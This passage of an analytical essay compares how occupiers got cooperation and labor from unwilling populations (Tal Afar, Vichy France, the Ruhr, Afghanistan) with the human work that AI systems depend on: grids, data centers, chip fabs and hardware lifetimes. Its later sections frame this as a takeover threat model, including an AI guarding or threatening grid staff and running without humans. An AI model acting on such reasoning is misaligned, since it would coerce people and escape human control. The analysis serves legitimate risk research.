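Nationalism, literacy and news coverage also spread during the twentieth century, among other changes. Lyall and Wilson tried to account for these changes by comparing governments within the same decade, and found that more mechanized ones still did worse. This makes it less likely that the result only reflects the passage of time, but some other difference between heavily and lightly equipped governments could still explain it. A model with mechanization alone also fit the data poorly, scoring only 0.02 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1.

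Later work on Iraq places more emphasis on how units use their vehicles. In *Death before dismount?*, an MIT master's thesis, Moyer concluded that mechanized forces can run successful counterinsurgency campaigns. Van Wie, an American infantry officer, describes an armored brigade that arrived in Ramadi in 2006, when insurgents controlled most of the city and carried out nearly 100 attacks a day. The brigade used tanks to drive them out, then set up 12 outposts and sent more soldiers out on foot. Violence fell steadily during its nine months there.

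Ramadi is in Anbar, where local leaders were turning against the militants at the same time, so the brigade cannot take all the credit. But the case shows that an army with tanks can still stay in close contact with civilians. Van Wie and a co-author also found that mechanized units in Iraq caused fewer civilian casualties than units on foot. They suggest that armor gives a crew time to check a target before firing, while soldiers in the open have to shoot back at once.

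This is evidence against the idea that vehicles themselves lose wars, but much weaker evidence against the importance of information. In Van Wie's account, tips from civilians become decisive once the army has cleared an area, because the remaining insurgents are hiding among the population. Lyall and Wilson had already acknowledged that some heavily mechanized armies win and some light ones lose.

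### Force first, cooperation afterward

Tal Afar, the Iraqi town whose sheiks would not identify insurgents in front of each other, became a showcase for American counterinsurgency. Lee (2025) argues in *Counterinsurgency Myths & Methods* that admirers of the campaign misread what happened there. By the time an armored regiment took over in 2005, the small light cavalry unit it replaced had lost control of the town and could no longer enter it without unacceptable losses. Sunni leaders refused to cooperate. Shia informants talked, but they often used the Americans to settle scores, and soldiers sometimes reached a target to find their informants arguing over which rival to eliminate.

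The regiment spent the summer driving tanks through the streets to draw fire and learn where the insurgents were. It built a 12-mile earth wall around the town and, in September, attacked with about 8,000 American and Iraqi troops. Forty air raids on the first night killed much of the insurgent leadership and caused dozens of civilian casualties. The regiment then set up 26 outposts inside the town. Sunnis joined the police in large numbers only after this, when residents also began giving more, and more reliable, information.

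Reconstruction also picked up after the fighting. In the hundred days before the assault, the Americans funded four projects and finished one, which supplied a boys' school. In the hundred days after it, they started 21, worth more than $6.2 million. Lee suspects that studies linking aid to lower violence have cause and effect backward, because troops may calm a district first and spending may follow within the same half-year. This is a reasonable worry about the Iraqi spending figures, but it does not explain why small projects did so much better than large ones.

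Lee concludes that local leaders will help only if they believe an army can tell good information from bad, act on it and protect whoever gave it. This is close to Kalyvas's view that control produces cooperation. But Lee's evidence is about the order of events, and does not show that the regiment could have kept the town quiet without the help it later received.

In *Bullets Not Ballots*, Hazelton (2021) re-examines campaigns whose success other writers credit to good government, including those in Malaya, Greece, the Philippines and Oman. She argues that governments won them by using force against civilians and buying off rival elites, without democratic reform. If she is right, a government can win without doing much for ordinary people or being liked by them.

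However, her cases are successes, and governments that lost also used a great deal of force, as the United States did in Vietnam and the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan. Studying winners can show that reform was unnecessary, but not that force decided the outcome. Buying off elites also gets cooperation, even if it comes from a few powerful people instead of a whole population. Lee also questions whether governments today could get away with what they did in these older wars, because news of brutality now travels much further.

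### When brutality works and when it backfires

Most researchers have thought that indiscriminate violence helps insurgents, for the reasons Kalyvas gives. His review cites at least a hundred studies and 45 historical cases in which it provoked more resistance. But such cases can be misleading. After German troops destroyed the Russian village of Liakhovo during the Second World War, the number of partisan bands in the surrounding region rose from 39 to 74. Nobody knows how many there would have been if the Germans had left the village alone, or how many people decided not to join out of fear.

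*Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall 2009) paired Chechen villages that Russian artillery shelled between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages that were not shelled, and measured how insurgent attacks changed. Attacks fell by 24 percent in the shelled villages relative to the others. Shelling that killed more people or destroyed more property did not provoke more attacks.

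The comparison works only if the Russians were not choosing to shell villages that were about to become quieter anyway. Lyall argues, in part, that much of the shelling had little to do with what the villagers were doing. According to a passage quoted in Good Authority's *Hangover treatments*, he attributed 29 percent of the shelling from Russia's main base to drunken soldiers.

He offers two reasons why shelling might suppress attacks. It can drive away the people who feed and shelter insurgents, and it can turn those who stay against insurgents who draw fire on the village and cannot protect it. The second reason still depends on civilians, who may petition the insurgents to leave, form their own militias or change sides, any of which helps a government they hate.

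A drop in attacks around a village does not show that the war is being won, and people who wanted revenge may have taken it somewhere else. Lee also cites work on Vietnam by Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin as a case of the opposite effect, in which more bombing led to more insurgent violence. Dell and Querubin used sharp cutoffs in American military strategy to isolate the effect of bombing.

The amount of force relative to a government's control might explain the difference. Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace, Part II* reports on research by Yuri Zhukov, who examined 35,130 incidents of government violence and 9,451 of rebel violence in Chechnya between 2000 and 2012. He then checked the pattern against data from 71 other countries. He found that a government does worst when it uses some repression but not enough, because this angers people without taking away the rebels' ability to fight.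 Authoritarian governments have a good chance of staying in power, but only while they can maintain effective surveillance and control. They still need information, although people don't have to volunteer it.

### Popularity, cooperation and victory

Comparing wars that governments won with wars they lost gives a better idea of how often force alone succeeds. In *Paths to Victory* (2013), Christopher Paul and three colleagues at the RAND Corporation compared 71 insurgencies since the Second World War. Among the 59 they considered most informative, governments that concentrated on destroying the insurgents won 32 percent of the time. Those that also tried to reduce people's reasons for rebelling, or put that first, won 73 percent of the time. This gap may partly exist because governments rely on force alone when they face demands they will never grant, and those wars may be harder to win.

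The RAND researchers also separated popular support from tangible support, meaning recruits, money, weapons, shelter and information. Where the two diverged, the outcome followed tangible support. Together with Hazelton's cases and Tal Afar, this is strong evidence that a counterinsurgent doesn't have to be popular. Popularity probably helps, but a government can win without it if it can cut off the insurgents' tangible support.

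Local cooperation also doesn't guarantee victory. Lyall and Wilson estimate that insurgents with both foreign aid and a refuge across the border reduced a government's chance of winning by 87 percent after 1917, and that being a foreign occupier reduced it by 59 percent. Information from villagers doesn't remove either disadvantage. Large numbers of Algerians served in France's forces during the Algerian war, but the independence movement outlasted the French by influencing politics in France.

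The best-supported claim is that a counterinsurgent needs some local cooperation. Even the most coercive campaigns usually relied on informers, defectors, local police or friendly elites, and force often worked by making such people available. The main exceptions are campaigns that removed the population altogether. Britain won the Boer War of 1899 to 1902 partly by putting civilians in concentration camps, where they could no longer feed or hide the fighters. A ruler who needs those people's work would lose much more by doing this, because farmers in a camp cannot bring in a harvest.

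## How have occupying powers got work out of unwilling populations?

Occupiers can check whether people are working more easily than whether they are sharing what they know. An officer can't see whether a villager is holding back a name, but he can count the coal wagons that leave a mine. If too few leave, he knows whom to pay, threaten or replace.

### German rule in France and Denmark

When Germany defeated France in June 1940, it gained control of the second-largest economy in continental Europe. About 1,500 German officials and 6,000 German police administered some forty million French people. In Denmark, where the government stayed in office and kept running internal affairs, the number of Germans was apparently 89. Bruce Charlton's blog post *"Soft" totalitarianism in the Third Reich* (2025) takes that figure from the military historian Rowland White and gives 3,000 for Norway, a country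 with fewer people. The figure for Denmark is thinly sourced and can only cover administrators, because Germany also kept troops there, and the Danes knew those troops could use force against them.

Germany could occupy France with so few people because it gave its orders to the officials who already ran the country. The armistice obliged the French government to carry out the occupier's regulations through its own administration, according to *Nazi players and Institutions in the Context of the Spoliations in France*, a history from France's national institute of art history (INHA). In the occupied zone, German staff in 79 field commands and 152 district commands worked alongside the French prefectures and subprefectures. From 1941 Germany sent most of its fighting units to the Balkans and the Soviet Union and thinned out these commands too. Large numbers of new troops arrived only after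 August 1942, to resist an Allied landing.

Germany charged France 400 million francs a day in "occupation costs", cut this to 300 million in 1941 and raised it to 500 million by 1943, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2008). *How Occupied France Financed its own Exploitation in World War II*, a working paper, puts the payments at 19.5 percent of French GDP in 1940, about 37 percent in each of the next two years and 55.5 percent in 1943. They fell to 27.9 percent in 1944, when the Allies drove the Germans out. These shares add up to about one and three-quarter years of French output. By the paper's estimate, the French would have had to cut their consumption by 16 percent for twenty years to cover the payments.

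Germany also took workers from France, putting prisoners of war into its munitions industry and conscripting 649,000 civilians for its factories. Together they made up about a tenth of the French labor force. In *The long shadow of Vichy*, Eugene White, one of the three economists, attributes the steady flow of resources to the collaboration of most of the remaining French elite and the passive acquiescence of most other people. Hunger probably helped too, since adults were living on about 1,500 calories a day and few families can have had the food or savings to last through a long strike.

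The payments overstate how much work Germany got. At first they were so large that the Germans could not spend them all, and the unspent francs bought no goods or labor. The labor draft also hurt Germany, since each man sent there left a French farm or factory short-handed, and some of the men threatened with the draft joined the Resistance instead. Even so, *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White 2008), the published version of the research, describes the payments as among the largest international transfers on record and a significant contribution to the German war effort.

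### Does conquest pay?

Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, concluded that a ruthless invader can profit from occupying an industrial society by repressing opposition and compelling the defeated to collaborate. He studied the German occupations of both world wars, the occupation of the Ruhr, the Japanese empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. He disagrees with some scholars of international relations, who have argued that industrial societies are no longer worth conquering because nationalism turns an occupied country into a quagmire.

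Liberman argues that economic development makes a society easier to exploit. A subsistence farmer can hide grain and live on it, but a steelworker depends on wages and on trains that bring food into the city, and an occupier can stop both. People in rich societies also have more to lose. Liberman considers it a conservative estimate that a conquered country would contribute half as much as a committed ally of the same size.

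His claim is narrower than the question in his title. Times Higher Education's *Vassals can be good for you*, a review of the book, calls his answer so heavily qualified that it is almost abstract. He says conquest "pays" if the invader can use the captured economy for its own purposes, whether or not the gains cover the cost of the war. He also accepts that conquest fails to pay if the occupier lacks the will to be harsh, puts strategic aims ahead of profit, has too little time or has taken too poor a country. The first exception is a problem because one can say of almost any failed occupation that the occupier lacked will.

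People in occupied Europe may also have cooperated mainly because they thought Germany had won. This explanation doesn't fit French payments well, since they peaked in 1943, when a German victory had become much less likely. It fits Denmark better, where strikes and sabotage spread in the summer of 1943. In August the Danish government refused German demands for a crackdown and stopped functioning, and Germany imposed martial law. A few dozen German administrators could run the country only while Danish ministers were willing to do most of the work.

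### The Ruhr refuses

The Ruhr, the center of German coal and steel, came closer to a complete refusal than any part of wartime France did. Germany owed reparations for the First World War, partly in coal, and in January 1923 it missed its monthly coal quota for the 34th time in 36 months. French and Belgian troops marched in on January 11, along with engineers who expected to run the mines and railways with the German workers already there.

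The German government had no army fit to resist, so it called for passive resistance and promised to pay for it. Officials refused orders, and railway workers would not move coal for the French. Two days after French soldiers arrested five leading mine owners for withholding deliveries, 75,000 mine and steel workers walked out, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. Railway workers tore up rails and blocked lines with empty wagons and lumber.

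The British government later gave Parliament figures for what the Allies had received, which Hansard (1924), the official record of debates, preserves:

| Period | Average coal deliveries per month (tons) |
|---|---|
| 1922, before the occupation | 1,505,000 |
| January to September 1923, during passive resistance | 547,700 |
| October 1923 to January 1924, after it ended | 996,400 |

Deliveries therefore fell by almost two-thirds, and the effect of the refusal on the occupiers was larger because the 1923 figure includes 129,600 tons a month that Germany kept sending to Italy as ordinary reparations. That leaves about 418,000 tons for everyone else. The later figures are estimates and omit some coal that Luxembourg bought directly.

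But coal shipments from the Ruhr never stopped. France seized stocks from the pitheads, and by April some Germans had gone back to work. According to EBSCO, France had to send 75,000 troops and thousands of administrators, engineers and railway workers to keep the coal moving. Far fewer Germans administered all of France two decades later, although the comparison is rough because the Ruhr figure includes combat troops.

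### What the refusal cost each side

The French prime minister, Raymond Poincaré, said in May 1923 that the occupation of the Ruhr was already paying for itself. According to *Ruhr Occupation* (1923), a report in New Zealand's Wanganui Chronicle, he put costs up to May 1 at 63.65 million francs. He put income at 36 million francs from customs, licenses, forests and fines, plus 36.68 million francs' worth of seized coal and coke, leaving a surplus of about 9 million. Poincaré was defending his own policy, and he left out what French steelmakers lost when German coke stopped arriving.

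Historians still disagree about how much the occupiers gained from the Ruhr. Sally Marks, in *The Myths of Reparations* (1978), calculates that the occupying powers and the United States received nearly 900 million gold marks after all expenses, most of it after the resistance had ended. Conan Fischer, in the encyclopedia article *Ruhr Occupation* (1914-1918-online, 2016), writes that France derived little material benefit. They differ partly because Marks weighs receipts against the cost of the occupation, while Fischer also considers the weakness of French finances and the failure of France's larger ambitions in the Rhineland.

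Germany's losses were much greater. One estimate puts the damage to the Ruhr's economy at 3.5 to 4 billion gold marks, around four times Marks's estimate of the occupiers' net gain. The occupation killed about 137 civilians. France sealed the border between the Ruhr and the rest of Germany, which disrupted food supplies so badly that families sent as many as 300,000 hungry children to farms elsewhere.

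The German government paid between 60 and 100 percent of wages in the Ruhr while its tax receipts were collapsing, and it covered the gap by printing money. The mark, already weak, traded at about 17,000 to the dollar in January and at trillions by the end of the year. The payments soon bought very little food. Riots broke out in the Ruhr, and a wave of strikes across Germany helped bring down Chancellor Wilhelm Cuno in August. His successor, Gustav Stresemann, called off the resistance on September 26, after eight and a half months.

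France nevertheless failed to get what it wanted. The franc was falling, and American and British pressure led France to accept the Dawes Plan of 1924, which eased Germany's payments and required France to leave the Ruhr. The last troops left in August 1925. The Global Nonviolent Action Database counts this outcome as achieving two of Berlin's main goals. The resistance may have contributed by making the occupation more expensive and more unpopular abroad, but France made the concessions after the workers had gone back, when it needed foreign loans. If Germany had been poorer or more isolated, it might have suffered as much without winning any concessions.

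### Truckers and guards in Afghanistan

American forces in Afghanistan paid local people for work that their own soldiers could have done only at great cost. *Warlord, Inc.*, a June 2010 report by the staff of a U.S. House subcommittee, investigated how supplies reached the troops. Under a $2.16 billion contract called Host Nation Trucking, eight companies and their subcontractors carried more than 70 percent of the goods going to troops in the field, in 6,000 to 8,000 truck missions a month.

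The contract made the trucking companies responsible for their own security. A convoy of 300 trucks from Kabul to Kandahar might travel with 400 to 500 armed guards, supplied mostly by warlords and militia commanders who had some control over the road. The investigators concluded that the companies were paying these men tens of millions of dollars a year for protection, and that some of the money was probably reaching the Taliban. Military officials knew little about what happened to a convoy after it left the base.

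The arrangement got the Army its food, fuel and ammunition, but the commanders who guarded the trucks could also have them attacked, and everyone involved knew it. Dexter Filkins reported in *The New York Times* that Afghan authorities had barred two large security companies from the Kabul–Kandahar highway that May, after their guards had shot at civilians. Trucks piled up, insurgents attacked a convoy, and the authorities soon let the companies back. Some officials suspected the companies of arranging the trouble.

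The guards had power over the supply line, and they used it to raise their price instead of closing the road. A commander who drove the Americans out would have lost his best customer. He could also deal with both sides, much as Kalyvas expects villagers to do in evenly contested areas. An army that buys work this way can keep operating for years, but it may be helping to fund attacks on its own soldiers.

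### Aircraft without mechanics

The Afghan government, America's ally, lost the foreign contractors who repaired its air force's aircraft, though none of them had gone on strike. The air force had grown more dependent on these contractors. Afghan mechanics could do most of the work on their old Russian-built Mi-17 helicopters, but the United States had been replacing these with American Black Hawks, which the Afghans were still years away from maintaining alone.

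In February 2020 the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw contractors as well as soldiers. In April 2021 the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), the American watchdog for spending in the country, passed on a military assessment that without contractors, none of the Afghan air force's aircraft types would remain effective in combat for more than a few months.

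Most of the contractors left that spring and summer. SIGAR reported that the share of Black Hawks ready to fly fell from 77 percent in April and May to 39 percent in June. American advisers outside the country tried to guide Afghan mechanics over video calls. The Taliban took Kabul on August 15.

Readiness declined partly because the mechanics left, but also because the Taliban were attacking across the country and crews were flying their aircraft at least 25 percent beyond the recommended maintenance intervals. The government's fall also had causes other than grounded helicopters. SIGAR later named the decision to withdraw both troops and contractors as the most important single cause of the army's collapse, partly because it destroyed soldiers' confidence that they could win. The case is still the clearest example here of how quickly a modern force can decay without a fairly small group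 of specialists. It is weaker evidence about refusal, because the contractors left when Washington withdrew them, and they had wages and safety to go home to, which people living under an occupier usually do not.

### When withholding work succeeds

Workers have the most power when a ruler would run out of what they supply before it could replace them. French soldiers in the Ruhr could guard a heap of coal, but they could not run an unfamiliar railway after its staff had taken down the signs from stations and signal boxes. The Ruhr's coal syndicate had also moved its headquarters, records and operating plans to Hamburg, out of French reach. France brought in its own railway workers, who took several months to get the trains running properly. That was a serious delay, but the refusal had to outlast it to defeat the occupation, and it did not. In Afghanistan, training a Black Hawk mechanic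 took years, but the government had only months before it fell.

An occupier that urgently needs goods or labor is therefore easier to pressure. In January 1923, France was at peace, with no enemy about to exploit a shortage, and Poincaré said French metalworking firms were prepared to shut down completely if necessary. American troops in remote Afghan bases could not wait a season for fuel, so their suppliers could charge a great deal. But urgency can also make an occupier more brutal. Germany needed French output most in the later years of the occupation, and it responded by taking more money, drafting more workers and repressing resistance more harshly.

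Doing a job badly can be safer for a worker than refusing to do it, if nobody can easily check the work. Coal output is easy to check because anyone can see whether a wagon is full. Information about a mine, the repair of a gearbox and the protection of a convoy are much harder to inspect. Ruhr officials hid files and gave the French false information, which an occupier could mistake for ordinary confusion. The occupier again faces something like the identification problem, because it can see that a machine has failed but doesn't know which of fifty mechanics, if any, caused the failure on purpose. It may punish all fifty, but it will need some of them to repair the machine.

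Threats have a similar drawback when skilled people are scarce. French courts in the Ruhr passed between 120,000 and 150,000 sentences, most of which expelled people to unoccupied Germany. The expulsions removed organizers and frightened others, but expelled railwaymen could no longer drive trains there. Wages and food are often more practical means of control because they leave workers at their posts. Some people in the Ruhr understood that food could be used this way and refused to eat at soup kitchens the occupiers had set up.

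The workers could refuse those meals only because somebody else was feeding them. Workers who refuse to work need money from a source that the occupier doesn't control, and the money has to keep its value. A government across the border paid the Ruhr's workers until inflation made their wages nearly worthless. In France, the Vichy government collected money for the occupier, and a railwayman who refused to work could expect French officials to stop his pay and French police to come looking for him.

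Employers and unions in the Ruhr also started out on the same side, which is rare, and neighbors shunned Germans who fraternized with French soldiers. That unity weakened as food ran short. Saboteurs killed at least eight people they considered collaborators, and in October separatists backed by France and Belgium tried to break the Rhineland away from Germany. The Afghan guards had never been united. They competed for the same contracts, so a commander who refused to protect American trucks would mostly have lost business to a rival.

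## Which human work do AI systems depend on today?

The Ruhr's workers had power as long as France needed their coal and could not replace them. Judging AI's position in the same way requires knowing who keeps it running, how long those people take to train, and how long the machines would last without them. The only figure Cotra and Lee had was her guess of tens of millions of people, which Lee did not dispute. Cotra wanted someone to map the whole chain of mines, factories, power plants, networks and data centers that makes and runs AI. Nobody appears to have published such a map or a better count since.

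The supply chain behind AI has no clear boundary. The interviewer Clara Collier found it hard to separate the chips and power that support AI from the rest of the economy. An electrician who repairs the line to a data center may also repair the line to a hospital. Far more people therefore contribute to AI than it could not do without, and only the number of essential workers matters if workers refuse.

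### Power stations and grids

Electricity has the best statistics. About 22.6 million people worked in generating, moving and storing it in 2024, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures in Balkan Green Energy News' *IEA, Employment in the energy sector is growing twice as fast*. Batteries International's *BESS investments energizing power sector jobs, says IEA* (2026) reports that a third of power workers, more than 7 million, were building and installing equipment, and another 3.5 million were manufacturing it. If the 22.6 million includes both groups, about 12 million workers remain, most of whom presumably operate and maintain existing equipment.

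Nearly all electricity workers would have their jobs without AI, because most electricity goes to homes, factories and offices. But a utility that supplied only AI could not cut its staff in proportion, because a power station needs roughly the same crew whether a tenth of its output or all of it goes to data centers.

Energy work is unusually skilled. According to the IEA, more than half of all energy workers are applied technical staff, such as electricians, pipefitters and power-line workers, compared with a quarter of workers across the economy. Replacements are already scarce, and in nuclear power 1.7 workers are nearing retirement for every young person who enters. Energy companies use AI to speed up permits, train staff and run their systems more efficiently, but the IEA finds that this does little to reduce the need for people who build, operate and maintain equipment by hand.

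On March 23, 2020, as COVID-19 spread through New York, 37 employees of the New York Independent System Operator (NYISO), which runs the state's grid, moved into trailers at its two control centers for eight weeks. NYISO's *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026) lists them as 31 grid operators, two managers, two facilities staff and two caterers. Seven of the team were on duty at a time, working 12-hour shifts to balance the electricity supply for nearly 20 million people, according to Daily Energy Insider's *In isolation, NYISO volunteers work to keep power running*.

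NYISO could not easily have hired substitute operators. In Greentech Media's *New York’s Coronavirus Threat Pushes Grid Operators to Work and Live*, NYISO's operations manager said that operators need months of training on software that updates tens of thousands of data points every six seconds. Many had previously run reactors on nuclear submarines or worked in air traffic control.

But the seven people on duty relied on workers at power stations and distribution companies to carry out their instructions and keep New York lit. One such company, National Grid, had 200 control-center employees living at work for 30 days at a time, according to WBUF's *National Grid Buffalo Employees Are Living at Work During COVID-19 Pandemic*. The NYISO crew, who were volunteers, also depended on outside supplies, and ate frozen pot pies and macaroni for the first few days until deliveries of fresh food resumed.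 An AI that wanted to keep such a crew at work could easily guard or threaten 31 people, but it would have a serious problem if they refused.

### Data centers and networks

Data centers take thousands of people to build and far fewer to run. The permanent staff watch the electrical and cooling systems, service the backup generators, replace broken servers, receive deliveries and guard the site. Quartz (2026) compared construction crews with permanent staff at three large American projects:

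| Site | Construction workers | Permanent staff |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 4,000 at the peak | 57 required by contract; probably a few hundred |
| Meta, Louisiana | About 5,000 | About 500 |
| Microsoft, La Porte, Indiana | 2,000 | Up to 600 |

Other counts differ, partly because they measure different things. Virginia's legislative auditors, quoted by the hiring-software company Classet, estimate that a typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce estimates that a typical data center supports fewer than 200 local jobs, including outside electricians, diesel suppliers and landscapers (Fortune, 2026). In *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*, Pitcock (2026) expects more than a thousand workers per site, but that figure allows for growth over time, and Pitcock is a senior vice president at Oracle, which was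 trying to win over the communities around its sites. A few hundred people per large campus seems a reasonable working number.

Software already handles many of the failures that interrupt AI training. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), Meta's engineers describe a training job on about 32,000 chips. The job was interrupted 2.3 times a day for every 1,000 servers, or about nine times a day in total if each server held the usual eight chips. Hardware caused 78 percent of the interruptions, most often through faults in the chips' memory. The job still spent 95 to 97 percent of its time on useful training, because software often restarted it without human help. People had to step in when a chip produced wrong numbers without reporting an error.

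Restarting a job on a healthy machine does not repair the broken one. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that engineers running a cluster of around 2,000 AI chips extended its longest uninterrupted run from 24 hours in March 2025 to almost 80 in July. Repairs still had to wait for an outside company to service the chips.

Most data center operators in *Global Data Center Survey 2025* (Uptime Institute, 2025) said they would let AI analyze sensor data and predict when parts need maintenance, but not control equipment or change settings. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that operators expected slightly less benefit from AI than before, and that more than half had trouble finding qualified staff. Staff fix outages but also cause them, most often by failing to follow procedures, and a data center without staff would avoid the outages they cause.

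Network maintenance is harder to concentrate in one place because someone has to be near each break, even if the job is small. Lee's examples are climbing telephone poles to replace fiber-optic cable and moving through crawl spaces to connect it.

### Chip factories, their machines and their materials

A chip factory, or fab, prints billions of tiny circuits onto silicon wafers. A handful of companies, above all Taiwan's TSMC, own the most advanced fabs, and all of them buy their most important machines from one Dutch company, ASML. These machines print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. To make that light, each machine fires 50,000 droplets of tin a second and hits every droplet twice with a laser. The blogger dnhkng writes in *The Silicon Leash* that ASML spent more than €6 billion on development over 17 years and has more than 5,000 suppliers.

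TSMC and ASML each employ tens of thousands of people, not counting their suppliers' workers. A fab can stop if it lacks a single part that only one supplier makes. Lee suspects fabs have already automated most of their routine tasks. They still need people because machines break, and someone with very specific knowledge has to be there at night to fix them.

AI systems also depend on workers in the countries that supply their materials. By dnhkng's figures, China does 60 to 70 percent of the world's rare-earth mining and 85 to 90 percent of the processing, and before 2022 Ukraine supplied about half of the purified neon that chipmakers use. A new rare-earth processing plant takes seven to ten years to build, and qualifying a new supplier of chipmaking chemicals takes two or three. Lee argues that if a resource comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do whatever the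 robots there cannot.

Many suppliers also depend on customers outside AI. A company that makes the light-sensitive coating for wafers may also sell to carmakers and medical device makers, and dnhkng argues that it would close the product line if those markets collapsed, even if AI companies still wanted to buy. dnhkng probably underestimates what a desperate customer would pay, or what a ruler could order a company to do. But the argument helps explain how a count could reach tens of millions, since the count would include people who have never worked on an AI chip.

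### Running AI and making more of it

Most of the human work AI systems depend on goes into making more AI or replacing hardware that will eventually wear out. At Meta's Louisiana site, builders outnumber the planned permanent staff ten to one. Nearly half of the world's power workers build or manufacture equipment. If the fabs, ASML and most of the mines closed tomorrow, the chips already in use would keep running.

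Just to keep existing systems running for a year, an AI would need power, cooling, network connections, repairs and a stock of parts. Some data center campuses are designed to generate part of their own power. In Abilene, one of the developers plans to hire turbine operators, technicians and maintenance staff. A campus like that might run with a few hundred people on site, as long as others kept sending gas and spare parts. Cotra's estimate of tens of millions of people is plausible for a supply chain that can keep growing, which a self-sufficient AI would have to manage. The number needed to keep a few campuses running for a year could be thousands of times smaller.

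Expansion takes more time and more people. *Counting Atoms*, a study of the physical supply chain, reports that a data center's building takes 12 to 18 months and its electrical infrastructure 18 to 36 months, and that welders, pipefitters and electricians are in short supply. Building also needs local consent. On November 3, 2026, American voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure on them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*.

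### How long would the machines run without people?

Power and cooling would probably fail first. Power problems are already the leading cause of serious data-center outages, according to Donnellan and colleagues. When the grid fails, batteries usually power a data center for minutes while diesel generators start, and the generators run until their fuel runs out, commonly after one to a few days. Losing cooling can be more urgent, because the densest racks of AI servers draw more than 100 kilowatts and nearly all of it turns into heat. Without cooling, the servers have to shut down within minutes to avoid damage. Backup pumps and chillers can cover a single failure, but nobody would be there to repair it before the next one.

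No operator has tried running a grid with nobody at work, so any estimate of how long it would last is a guess. Days or weeks seems likely in most places. Protective equipment isolates many faults automatically, but storms bring down lines, coal stations use up their stockpiles, and unrepaired damage leaves fewer routes for power. A dam or a solar farm wired directly to a data center might last longer.

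If the power stayed on, broken parts would become the problem over the following months. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM as having seen hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month in its AI clusters, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* cites a Meta study that found a much lower rate, 9 percent a year. The difference matters a great deal if nobody is making repairs. If a share f of the working machines fails in each period and none of them comes back, the share still working after t periods is (1 − f)^t:

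| Failure rate | Working after 1 year | After 3 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 percent a year | 91% | 75% | 57% |
| 2 percent a month | 78% | 48% | 23% |
| 5 percent a month | 54% | 16% | 2% |

These figures are rough. The IBM rate probably includes failures of cables, memory and other parts that fail more often than the processors, and some failed machines would work again after a restart. But failure rates may rise as equipment ages, and a single fault in a shared cooling loop could disable a whole room at once. Major data-center fires have also become somewhat more frequent, and Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026* (2026) names lithium-ion backup batteries as a contributing factor.

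Large transformers, which convert the grid's high voltage for local use, are especially hard to replace. *The Machine Behind AI*, an unsigned website, puts the wait for a new one at 128 to 144 weeks, or about two and a half years. That is the wait when everyone is at work. A transformer can last for decades, so a site might never need a new one during a stoppage. But if its only transformer failed and it had no spare, the site would lose power, even if its chips still worked.

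The chips should last for years, but estimates vary. The investor Michael Burry and Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton think two or three years is realistic, while AI Impacts, a research group, gives five to seven. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces one widely repeated claim of "three years at most" to a pseudonymous investor's tweet quoting an anonymous Google employee. The quotation seems to have come from an interview service that pays experts to sound confident.

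Goedecke's better evidence comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Among the best-cooled third of its processors, more than 95 percent survived three years. After six years, more than 90 percent of the processors in the coolest positions still worked, as did more than 60 percent of those in the warmest. Current AI chips draw more power than Titan's processors did, so they may wear out sooner. But according to *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025), Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in late 2025 that chips the company had shipped six years earlier were still running at full utilization. Google has said the same of its own eight-year-old AI chips. Both companies sell or rent chips and benefit from a reputation for durability, but if their chips failed outright after three years, they would find that hard to hide from customers.

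Much of the disagreement is about when a chip stops being worth running. A company that is short of electricity may scrap a working chip because a newer one does more with the same power. Fortune (2025) reports an analyst's view that older chips remain useful for answering users' questions, because a company can make up for their slower speed by using more of them. An AI cut off from new chips would have no newer ones to switch to, so it could keep using its old chips until they physically failed. A good share of them would probably last more than five years.

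A complete stoppage would therefore hurt AI most quickly through power and cooling. Electricians and grid operators could do damage within days, but they could also cut power to hospitals and water pumps, including those that serve their own families, which is a reason for them not to walk out. A strike at the chip fabs might have no visible effect for years. If TSMC's engineers stayed home, AI companies would stop growing but could keep using the chips they had.

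### Could AI restart a fab without its staff?

Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity could quite possibly take decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan know very specific details, such as which settings keep a particular machine from causing a particular problem. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it in their work without having written it down. An AI would need this knowledge to get work done rather than to find its enemies.

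Small error rates matter in a fab because they compound over many steps. Suppose that making a chip takes 1,000 steps and that an error in any one of them ruins it. If each step succeeds 99.99 percent of the time, about 90 percent of the chips work. At 99.9 percent, only 37 percent work, and at 99 percent, fewer than one in 20,000 do. A crew that is good at every step could therefore still produce almost no working chips, although real fabs can repair or tolerate some errors.

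The gap between TSMC and Samsung suggests that experience accounts for much of this. Both companies buy ASML's machines, but according to dnhkng, 80 to 90 percent or more of TSMC's chips worked in the recent 5-nanometer generation, compared with less than 50 percent of Samsung's. In the next generation, 3-nanometer, the figures were above 90 percent and around 50 percent. The second comparison is weaker evidence because Samsung had switched to a new transistor design and TSMC had not. Companies also rarely publish these numbers, so outsiders have to estimate them. TSMC gave American engineers 12 to 18 months of hands-on training in Taiwan before they worked in its Arizona fab. They had a lot to learn, but their training also shows that newcomers can learn it in well under two years if someone is willing to teach them.

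Cotra's first reply was that companies will have trained AI systems on this knowledge by the time it matters. Automating the Taiwanese worker's job is profitable, so somebody will teach it to an AI through reinforcement learning, in which a system improves through trial and reward. Lee doubted that the profit would be so large, since replacing the staff saves their salaries but may not make a fab run much faster. Cotra answered that AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, and that automation would let TSMC build more fabs, including in countries without enough trained people.

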